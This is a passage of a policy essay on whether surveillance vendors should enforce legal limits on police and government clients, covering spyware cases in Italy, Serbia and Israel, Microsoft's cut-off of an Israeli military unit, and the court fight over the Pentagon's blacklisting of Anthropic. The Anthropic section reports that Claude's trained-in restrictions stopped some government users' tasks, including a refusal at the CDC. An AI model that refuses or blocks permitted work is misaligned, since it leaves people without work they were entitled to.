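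On May 7 the committee's members visited both agencies, entered Cancellato's number into the database and the audit register, and found no sign that either agency had used Graphite on him and no request to authorize it. This is fairly good evidence if the register really cannot be erased. But the committee did not investigate the case of Ciro Pellegrino, the head of Fanpage's Naples newsroom, whom Apple had warned about spyware eight days before the visit.

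Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then examined Pellegrino's phone. Its report *Graphite Caught* describes traces of the same attacker's account on his phone and on that of another European journalist. Each spyware client normally has its own infrastructure, so the researchers concluded that one client had targeted both journalists, but they could not identify it. The client may not have been an Italian agency, because Paragon had government clients in many countries and did not stop them from targeting Italian numbers.

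In March 2026, prosecutors in Rome and Naples announced that a forensic examination had confirmed that Cancellato's phone was hacked but had not confirmed that Pellegrino's was, according to TechCrunch's *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*. The result for Pellegrino is consistent with Citizen Lab's, which concerned an attempt to infect his phone and did not establish that it had succeeded. The result for Cancellato shows that the committee was wrong to put so much weight on the lack of forensic proof, but it doesn't identify the attacker. In Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), researcher John Scott-Railton asks why earlier official investigations had not confirmed the hacking.

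Prosecutors also asked Paragon for information through the Israeli government. The company had publicly offered its help a year earlier, but *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that it had still not answered in June 2026. TechCrunch raises the possibility that Israel intervened. The investigation was still open in late November, when the rescue group Sea-Watch asked prosecutors to add the case of its Italian spokeswoman, according to Il Post's *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata* (2026). Experts found that someone had infected her phone in 2021 with spyware they could not identify. The Italian agencies began working with Paragon only in 2023, so her case is probably unrelated to those contracts.

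The agencies did use Graphite on Casarini and his colleague Giuseppe Caccia. The committee found that the agencies had the required authorization and had kept to Paragon's terms, because they were watching the two men over possible links to irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. On that interpretation, the ban on targeting activists has little effect, since an agency can nearly always describe its target some other way. The committee's dates are also puzzling, because it says the operation ended in May 2024 but that the government authorized Graphite for it that September. Citizen Lab found the spyware on Casarini's phone on seven dates between late December and the end of January.

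### Cellebrite and the Serbian police

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, makes tools that police connect to a seized phone to unlock it and copy its contents. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used these tools against activists and journalists. Its report, *Serbia*, describes at least two cases in which the authorities used Cellebrite's software to get past a phone's security, then secretly installed the spyware NoviSpy while police were interviewing the owner. Serbian police rejected the report.

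The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) adds that Serbia's police and Security Information Agency used the equipment outside the prescribed procedures and without criminal investigations. If so, they broke Serbia's rules as well as Cellebrite's.

Cellebrite announced an investigation, but the authorities kept using its tool before there was a result. According to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025), police held a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally on December 25, and Amnesty later found that someone had used Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone. Amnesty also found at least two more cases that its December report had not covered, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia*.

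On February 25, 2025, Cellebrite said that it had reviewed the allegations and "found it appropriate to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers," whom it did not name. The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation took this as confirmation of Amnesty's findings, but Cellebrite itself did not confirm them. heise online's *After Amnesty's accusations* notes that the company gave no details of what its investigation had found.

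Cellebrite also did not explain what it had been able to inspect. It may not have needed the police's records, because Amnesty's evidence came from the victims' phones and Cellebrite could compare the traces with its own software. Paragon, by contrast, had to ask its client for the logs. But evidence from victims covers only people who suspect that police have tampered with their phones and who find an expert to examine them.

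Two months is a long time for someone in police custody, even if it is quick for a corporate investigation. In December, Cellebrite could have suspended service to the agencies Amnesty named while it investigated. Officers would have lost a tool they also used in ordinary criminal cases, but the forensic evidence was specific enough to justify a temporary halt. *Serbia* (2025), Amnesty International's response to Cellebrite's decision, asked for a stop to all further exports of such technology until Serbia had independent oversight. This condition is stricter than anything Cellebrite announced, and it would prevent the company from quietly restoring service once the publicity had passed.

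### NSO's investigations of its own clients

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, has cut off clients more often than Paragon or Cellebrite, by its own count. It said in a 2021 transparency report that it had disconnected five clients for misuse since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million. The total was ten, according to court filings unsealed in 2024. NSO says that it cannot see whom its clients target, but that its contracts require them to hand over their system logs if it investigates. Paragon apparently either lacked this right or did not use it.

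A court's findings support one of NSO's terminations. In August 2020, the company warned Cherie Blair, a lawyer who was advising it, that someone might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyer Fiona Shackleton. A Citizen Lab researcher discovered the hacking independently at about the same time. The princess and the ruler were then fighting over their children in the High Court in London. The court later found that the ruler's agents had hacked the two women's phones, and NSO told the court that it had ended the client's contract. The case shows that a spyware company can sometimes discover misuse and warn a victim before the press reports it.

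There are reasons not to rely on NSO's account of cutting off clients. The company does not usually name them, so outsiders cannot check whether it ended their service or for how long. The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had canceled its Saudi contracts after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then resumed business with Saudi Arabia the following year. The Israeli government, which licenses NSO's exports, had encouraged it to keep working with the Saudis. A vendor that needs its own government's permission to sell may not be free to decide which clients to drop.

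NSO may also know more than it admits. In a lawsuit over the hacking of about 1,400 WhatsApp accounts, WhatsApp cited testimony by NSO employees that a client only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO insisted that its clients operate Pegasus themselves. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $168 million, according to AP's *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

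Outsiders made many of the worst cases public. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) recounts how an international group of journalists revealed in 2021 that NSO's clients had targeted dozens of European politicians, activists and reporters. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had requested surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign. Brejza told Rijtano that the bureau obtained 85,000 of his messages, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. If NSO's investigations were as effective as the company suggests, it should have stopped a case like this before an election.

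### Israeli police and Pegasus

In January 2022, the newspaper Calcalist reported that Israeli police had used Pegasus on protest leaders, mayors and others without court orders. The Israeli government asked a team led by Amit Merari, a deputy attorney general, to investigate. The team had official access to the police system, which neither the newspaper nor NSO could provide.

That August, Merari's team reported finding no sign that police had hacked the people on Calcalist's list without a court order, which was the newspaper's most serious allegation. But it found that the police's version of Pegasus could collect more than Israel's wiretapping law allowed, and that police had received information they had no authority to obtain. A vendor that cut off the police because of the article would have acted on a claim the review did not support, but ignoring the article would have left the excess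 functions running.

NSO did not publicly cut off the police, and doing so would have been a poor remedy. The better remedy was to remove the functions that the law did not permit, as Merari's team recommended. A vendor can do this before delivery if it knows the client's law. For example, Paragon's license for the Italian agencies excluded the use of a phone's microphone and camera.

Legal limits on spyware can also be hard to build into a product. In Italy, an agency needs approval from Rome's chief appeals prosecutor to intercept a live conversation, but only from the government to copy messages stored on a phone. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that stored messages can count as protected correspondence, and the parliamentary committee has asked for a law requiring the prosecutor's approval to copy them too. Until legislators act, a vendor could not be sure which approval its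 software should require.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft had announced in May that reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review.

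On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails with the client, because its privacy commitments did not allow them to look at the military's files. The records supported parts of the press reports, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry but kept its other contracts, including for cybersecurity.

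The reviewers could therefore establish that the client was using a large amount of storage, but not what was in it. Microsoft depended on journalists for that, and Smith credited The Guardian's reporting, which drew on sources and documents Microsoft did not have. This is a weaker basis for action than Amnesty's forensic evidence against the Serbian police, but a city's vendor could learn from the method. It might discover from billing records and support requests that a police department is running a banned live recognition system, without opening any images.

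Microsoft was also enforcing its own terms, which forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith did not say that the unit had broken Israeli law. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision would not harm the military's operations. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud service.

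That November, Microsoft gave its employees a new way to report concerns about how clients use its technology. In December the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate whether Microsoft had broken European law by processing the recordings. If the regulator found that it had, Microsoft would face liability as a processor for the processing it did before cutting off the client in September.

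### How the cases compare

| Case | Who exposed the suspected breach | What the vendor could inspect | What the vendor did | How the government answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp, then Citizen Lab | No target data without the agencies' consent | Joint suspension for new targets, then an end to the contracts | Denied spying on journalists and refused the log check |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty | Undisclosed, but Amnesty had published forensic traces | Stopped use by unnamed clients | Rejected Amnesty's report |
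| NSO and Dubai | NSO and Citizen Lab | Client's logs on request, by NSO's account | Ended the contract | The ruler denied the hacking |
| NSO and Israeli police | Calcalist, with errors | Client's logs on request, by NSO's account | No public cut-off | Official review with access to the system |
| Microsoft and Israel | The Guardian and partners | Business records but no client files | Disabled selected services | Said operations would not suffer |

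Outsiders usually found the problem first because the vendor was unable or unwilling to look. Spyware companies design their products so that the company does not hold clients' data, partly because intelligence agencies would not buy them otherwise. Flock does hold its clients' search logs, so these cases are weak evidence of what a plate reader vendor could detect. They are more relevant to software that runs on a police department's own computers, as some face recognition systems do.

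Governments could also make it harder for outsiders to find breaches. The Italian committee worried that WhatsApp's alerts had exposed lawful intelligence operations, and asked parliament to consider letting a public body review such alerts before companies send them. This would protect real investigations, but Cancellato might never have learned of the attack on his phone if an official could have withheld the warning. The European Parliament had recommended almost the opposite in 2023, asking governments to notify people they had put under surveillance, but Saskia Bricmont, a member who served on its inquiry, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done."

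The clearest case of a client breaking its own country's law is the Israeli police, who the review found had gone beyond it. Serbian police also broke their own law if, as the Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation says, they skipped the required procedures. Italian law forbids even the intelligence agencies to spy on registered professional journalists, according to Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*, but nobody has shown that an Italian agency hacked Cancellato. The agencies' surveillance of Casarini was lawful according to the committee, so the only rule they could have broken was Paragon's. Microsoft, too, publicly cited only its own terms. In Dubai's case, the London court considered hacking in Britain, not whether the ruler's agents had broken Emirati law.

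Only the Israeli police case therefore resembles a vendor discovering that a city's police have clearly broken the city's own law, and in that case the vendor took no public action. The other cases are better evidence of what happens after a vendor cuts off service than of whether vendors will enforce local restrictions.

### What a cut-off achieves

Unit 8200 could apparently leave Microsoft within days because it needed storage, which several companies sell. Spyware clients have alternatives too. According to *Spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), an Italian company that supplies the police made its own spyware and disguised it as an app for people seeking asylum. Nothing suggests that AISE or AISI switched to that product, but Italy still had suppliers after Paragon left. Serbia's authorities already had NoviSpy and used Cellebrite to get it onto locked phones, so losing Cellebrite may have made NoviSpy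 harder to use, though nobody has measured whether it did.

A city police department would have more trouble replacing a camera network than moving files between cloud services, because a competitor would have to install new cameras. A cut-off could therefore stop an illegal use for months, but it would also stop lawful searches. AISE used Graphite to find fugitives and investigate terrorism and fuel smuggling, among other things, and no one has published an estimate of what AISE lost. Microsoft's approach of disabling selected services does less damage, as long as the vendor can tell which services the client is misusing.

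Vendors can also find new clients. Paragon now has an active contract with ICE, which told lawmakers it uses Paragon's spyware against terrorism and drug trafficking. A vendor that leaves one government may therefore lose little money and gain a reputation for ethics. But it can also lose much more than one contract, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon excluded it.

Continuing to serve an abusive client can be risky for a vendor's executives. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, over its use against a journalist and others. They face up to eight years in prison, though the court suspended their sentences pending appeal. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The people who ordered the surveillance remain unidentified, so only people on the supplier's side have been convicted so far.

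Ending service also does little for the victims by itself. More than a year after Paragon left Italy, Cancellato still did not know who had hacked his phone, and prosecutors were waiting for the company to answer their questions. Once the contracts had ended with no further demands on either side, Paragon could no longer offer to restore service in return for access to the logs. Paragon would have done better to keep the suspension in place, extend it to existing targets, and make restoring service conditional on an inspection by someone both sides accepted, such as a court-appointed expert.

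A vendor supplying a city could likewise wait before terminating its contract. It could first notify the city and block the forbidden use, as in the model clause, and then require the department to preserve its logs. Terminating the contract makes sense if the department refuses an independent inspection, or if inspectors confirm a breach and the city does nothing about it. Even then, the vendor should keep its own copies of the relevant records for as long as the law allows, because a resident or a prosecutor may need them long after the contract ends.

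## Whether a private firm should overrule a public agency

Critics object to a private vendor blocking a police search even when the vendor is right about the law. They point out that voters elect the council, which controls the police, while the vendor answers to its owners. The vendor may also misread the law or apply it only to some clients, and voters can't remove it. Letting it decide when police may use a tool they depend on gives it power over a public service that no voter granted. On this view, enforcement should stay with councils, courts and regulators.

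These worries all have some basis, but they are much stronger objections to a vendor that imposes its own rules than to one that applies the council's.

### Objections to vendor enforcement

Voters did not choose Flock to supervise the police, but they elect most sheriffs directly and can replace the mayor or council that a police chief works for. Supporters of vendor enforcement reply that a vendor applying a surveillance ordinance needs no mandate, because the council has already made the decision. That reply is incomplete, because lawmakers who pass a ban also choose who will enforce it, usually themselves, the courts or residents. Berkeley's code, for example, lets the council cancel a surveillance contract but gives the vendor no role. A vendor that appoints itself as an extra enforcer therefore bypasses the council's procedure, even though it is following the council's rule. The council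 can solve this by giving the vendor the job in the contract, as the model clause does.

Voters can't remove a vendor's chief executive, but they can vote out officials who keep a bad vendor. Mountain View's council dropped Flock within months of learning what had happened there. This remedy is weaker when one company dominates the market, since a city that leaves Flock also loses easy access to its neighbors' cameras. It also works only if officials know what the vendor has done, so a vendor should tell the city about every use it blocks.

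A vendor with thousands of clients will sometimes misread their local rules. Supporters of vendor enforcement argue that a mistaken block is easier to undo than a mistaken search, which is usually true but not in an emergency. It is safer to limit blocks to clear breaches and let the police chief override them, even though this will allow some disputed searches that a court later finds illegal.

The objection that vendors would enforce the law selectively is harder to answer. A vendor has commercial reasons to be strict with a small town and lenient with a state police force. Flock's record gives critics some support, since it blocked new links between California police and other states but left El Cajon's old ones in place. Public enforcers also choose their cases, but they have to defend their choices in court or to voters, while a vendor can overlook a breach without anyone knowing. The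 best reply is to make enforcement a duty, which leaves the vendor less discretion to abuse.

Critics also worry about what else a vendor could do with its power to block. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in the Anthropic case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces face "operational uncertainty" when an essential AI vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Police could reasonably fear the same during a manhunt. But a company that hosts police software has this power whether or not anyone asks it to enforce ordinances, as Flock showed when it opened Mountain View's camera to searches from across the country. Forbidding vendors to use that power on a council's behalf would not remove it. Thayer's argument also concerns lawful uses, so it has little force against a vendor that blocks only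 what the law forbids.

### An agency that has already overruled its council

Supporters of vendor enforcement also appeal to democracy, arguing that deferring to an agency respects voters only while the agency stays within the limits that voters' representatives set. When New Orleans officers took live alerts from Project NOLA, they bypassed limits set by the council. Anyone who had switched off those alerts would have been overruling a police force that had already overruled elected officials.

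Critics can reply that councils often tolerate small breaches. San Francisco, for example, did nothing about its police department's requests for outside face searches. A vendor that blocked those searches might have been stricter than the city's elected leaders wanted. But a council can only tolerate a breach it knows about, and it can publicly permit one by amending the ordinance. New Orleans council members tried to do that in 2025 and gave up, so the police were still bound by the existing rule.

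The critics' reply is stronger once the council has the facts. If a vendor sends the council clear evidence of a breach and the council decides to do nothing, the vendor can hardly claim that going further defends the council's authority, though it may still have a reason to stop helping.

No supplier has a duty to help a client break the law, and courts generally won't enforce a contract term that requires it. This reason for refusing doesn't depend on democracy. If a police captain asks an engineer to load a watchlist into a banned live system, the engineer can refuse without claiming any authority over the police, just as a locksmith can refuse to open a house for someone who doesn't live there.

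Critics can accept this principle and still object that most vendors don't handle searches one by one. Flock's system runs them automatically, so to refuse one, the company would have to build a filter or suspend a user, and both can stop lawful work. The principle therefore strongly supports refusing a particular request or leaving a banned function switched off. It gives much less support for searching a client's logs for breaches, which goes well beyond declining to help and requires permission from the contract or a law.

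The principle also applies only if there is a breach. El Cajon's police would say they were asking Flock to help them share data lawfully, and until a court decides otherwise, Flock can't prove them wrong.

### When the law should enlist a third party

Legal scholars have asked a similar question about accountants, lawyers and banks. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman considered when the law should make a private party prevent someone else's misconduct by withholding support. An auditor who refuses to approve false accounts, for example, can keep a fraudulent company from selling shares. Kraakman set out four conditions for this kind of third-party enforcement:

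1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The third party lacks adequate private incentives to prevent it.
3. The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
4. Legal rules can lead the third party to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties work reasonably well against an officer who stalks a former partner, because the department usually wants to punish him, but they have done little against departments that evade their own rules. Some cities, however, have barely tried to enforce their ordinances. A city like San Francisco, where no office was checking compliance, could hire an inspector before concluding that it needs its vendors to enforce the law against its police.

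Private incentives are not enough to make vendors enforce local restrictions, because vendors depend on business from the departments they would have to stop. Bad publicity has pushed Flock to act, but usually too late to prevent the searches.

Whether Kraakman's other two conditions hold depends on how the agency evades the rule. A vendor that hosts a live recognition system can reliably keep it switched off and easily check whether anyone has turned it on. It can also easily block outside accounts or find "ICE" in a log. It can do little about favors between departments or false reasons for a search. Police might also switch to a less strict vendor, but a city can limit this by writing the same duties into all its surveillance contracts.

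Kraakman's conditions therefore support making vendors enforce bans on whole functions and limits on outside access, but not making them responsible for every officer who lies about a search or asks a neighbor for help.

The comparison with auditors is limited because Kraakman was concerned mainly with private wrongdoers. An auditor who refuses to approve false accounts can expect the authorities' support, but a police vendor would be refusing service to part of the government, whose officials may be able to punish it.

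### Technology companies as checks on surveillance

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook limit government surveillance because investigators need data that these firms hold. He described how they insist on formal legal process, challenge demands in court, design products that are hard to search, and campaign for new laws. His best-known example is Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers.

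Police vendors have much weaker reasons than Apple to resist the government. Apple sells phones to people whom the government might investigate, so protecting their data can be good for business. Flock's police clients do the searching, and most of the drivers in its database have never paid it anything. A vendor that depends on police contracts will rarely act as a check on the police without pressure from a law, a lawsuit or the press.

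Rozenshtein argued that these companies strengthen self-government when they bring surveillance before legislators, courts and the public, and weaken it when they design products that prevent the government from using its lawful powers. A police vendor that tells the council about a forbidden search helps elected officials control the police, but one that blocks searches the council has approved takes a choice away from those officials.

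Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either group. It set its own restrictions, which ruled out uses that might have been lawful. But it stated them openly in its contract terms, and the Pentagon could buy AI models elsewhere. Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

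American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser acceptable use policy than it gave commercial clients, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

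The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, it asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address." Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

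In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk," or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods the government needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

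Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, had written the memo that justified it. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close."

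Hegseth had acted under two laws, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged his actions in two separate courts. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole power to review decisions under the second law.

### Two rulings under two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it on September 25, by two votes to one.

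| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person," whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A later chance was enough |
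| Result | Struck down the designation | Left the designation in force |

Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and she found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. The restrictions on military use were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose "sweeping penalties" on a company for criticizing it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

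The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Explaining the majority's view in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would keep working as needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch," but the majority answered that the company could change Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use old versions forever.

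Lin's more detailed account of the facts weakens the majority's examples. One refusal happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority's point about new versions is stronger, because a client that needs regular updates depends on its supplier's future choices. But that is true of every AI vendor, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models.

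The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. The majority emphasized that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin emphasized the officials' own words, including Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." There would have been no dispute without the refusal, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to the military.

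Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without deciding the free speech question. The law lists "manipulate" after acts such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

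Henderson's reading seems better. In 2018 Congress used "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary," and the majority could reasonably give that broader wording some effect. But the change only widens who can create a risk and leaves what they have to do the same.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

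### What the dispute means for a police vendor

Neither court had to decide whether a vendor may require a client to obey the law, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and complained about "unelected tech executives." A police chief who breaks a city council's ban can't easily make that argument, because elected officials imposed the ban.

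The client in these cases, the Pentagon, was also much more powerful than a city. A city can't designate a company under either law, since both govern federal purchasing. Judges give the Pentagon more deference on national security than they would give a police department that ignored an ordinance.

Still, enforcing a rule openly may not protect a vendor, because under the majority's reading a good motive is no defense. Suppose a company supplies AI software to both a city and a federal agency, and blocks the agency from the city's data because state law forbids the sharing. The agency might argue that the company had manipulated the product to deny its function. The company would have a good answer if the agency never had a right to the data. The law also requires a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably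 available. But that second requirement may not protect a vendor much, since the majority let the Pentagon make a "clean break" rather than examine each use of Claude.

A vendor can reduce the risk by making its enforcement predictable. The majority was worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Contract terms like those in the model clause would give a client much less reason to worry. Anthropic's two restrictions were clear in general terms, but the Pentagon and the company could still disagree about which uses they covered. A council's ban on a whole function is usually easier to apply.

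A vendor that criticizes its client in public has some protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which Lin cites, the Supreme Court extended free speech rights to independent contractors in the case of a trash hauler who had criticized the commissioners of a Kansas county. If a city canceled a contract because the vendor had told a newspaper about illegal searches, the vendor could therefore sue. But the protection may not cover the most important notices, those that a contract requires, because courts protect public employees less when they speak as part of their jobs and might treat these notices the same way. If the vendor refuses to run a search, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that the city could end the contract over the refusal itself. Councils should protect vendors in the ordinance or contract rather than leave them to rely on the Constitution.

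Even a vendor with a good legal case could suffer serious losses before winning it. More than 100 business clients contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and the company told Lin that the restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. When the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation in April, it described the possible losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." A small police software company, unlike Anthropic, probably could not afford to litigate in two courts at once.

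### The same principle with the politics reversed

Most documented evasions involve immigration or abortion, so people may support vendor enforcement only because they like the rules being enforced. A good way to test the principle is to imagine the same case with different politics.

Suppose a conservative county forbids its sheriff to use license plate readers to help federal agents enforce gun laws. A deputy searches for cars seen outside a gun show and enters "ATF assist" as the reason, meaning help for the federal firearms agency. The vendor should treat this search the same way as an "ICE assist" search in a city that bans immigration searches. Someone who wants to block only one of the two is defending a policy on immigration or guns rather than the authority of elected lawmakers.

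Suppose that no local rule forbids the search, but the vendor's owners support gun rights and block it anyway. Many people who admired Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon would probably object. They could point out that Anthropic announced its limits in advance. This difference is important because a city can refuse to buy a product with limits it dislikes, but not if the vendor adds them after the cameras are up. Still, both companies would be restricting lawful government work because of their own values, and a person who accepts one restriction because of its politics has no principled objection to the other.

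The hardest case is a law that requires police to cooperate with immigration authorities, such as Louisiana's. Suppose a police chief there quietly sets up a filter that hides data the department must provide. If vendors should report police who break a ban on immigration searches, it seems they should report this chief too.

A city could reasonably have its vendor enforce only laws that limit the use of a system, as the model clause does. The clause is meant to protect residents from forbidden searches, and a city may not want its vendor to become a general inspector of police. But the state legislature could require vendors to report police who share too little data. Anyone who supports vendor enforcement has to accept that lawmakers they disagree with can use it too. That may be a good reason for some privacy advocates to prefer limits that don't depend on a vendor's reports, such as deleting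 data quickly.

### Writing the rules and reporting breaches

One compromise between obeying every order and overruling the police is for a vendor to enforce only the limits that councils and states have adopted. This removes most of the democratic objections, but it leaves a gap when technology changes faster than the law, as Anthropic argued about AI surveillance. A vendor that saw a new danger could still warn lawmakers, sell the product with the function switched off, or decline to sell it. Officials would still make the decision, because they could turn the function on or find another supplier.

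Even if legislators set the rules, someone has to act when an agency breaks them. A vendor could report a suspected breach without judging it, by sending the evidence and the text of the rule to someone with authority, such as the city attorney, and acting on the answer. Data processors in Europe have a similar duty to warn their clients. The vendor needs no mandate to pass on facts, and if it has misread the law, the city attorney can correct the mistake before police lose access to anything.

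Deciding what to report still takes some judgment, since log entries such as Riverside's "hsinvest" can be misread. A vendor can avoid accusing the wrong people by asking a question instead of alleging a crime, and by reporting only specific evidence. Police may also worry that reports will expose their investigations. That is a good reason to limit who receives the details, but not to hide a possible breach from the council.

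The main drawback is delay, because the disputed use continues until someone answers. The delay is acceptable in a disputed case like El Cajon's, but much less so when a council has banned a function outright, so the model clause treats such bans differently.

If the council receives a vendor's evidence and does nothing, the vendor can send the evidence to a regulator, if the law or contract allows, and refuse to take any further part in the breach. It should not keep looking for ways to punish the police. In the invented case, the engineer who logged in to repair the live recognition system could report the watchlist and leave the fault unrepaired.

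## Checking the vendor's own enforcement

A vendor that agrees to report its client's breaches has a reason to overlook them, because the client pays it. If it does overlook one, the police are unlikely to complain, and the council may never find out. So someone other than the vendor has to check both the searches and what the vendor did about them.

### What a vendor gains by overlooking a breach

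A vendor can lose its contract by reporting misuse. In August 2026, Flock representatives told the police chief of St. Charles County, Missouri, about the company's audit tool. Two days later he learned of an abnormal pattern of searches by a civilian employee, and the department then stopped using Flock, according to KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026). Other vendors could conclude that they are better off not mentioning such tools.

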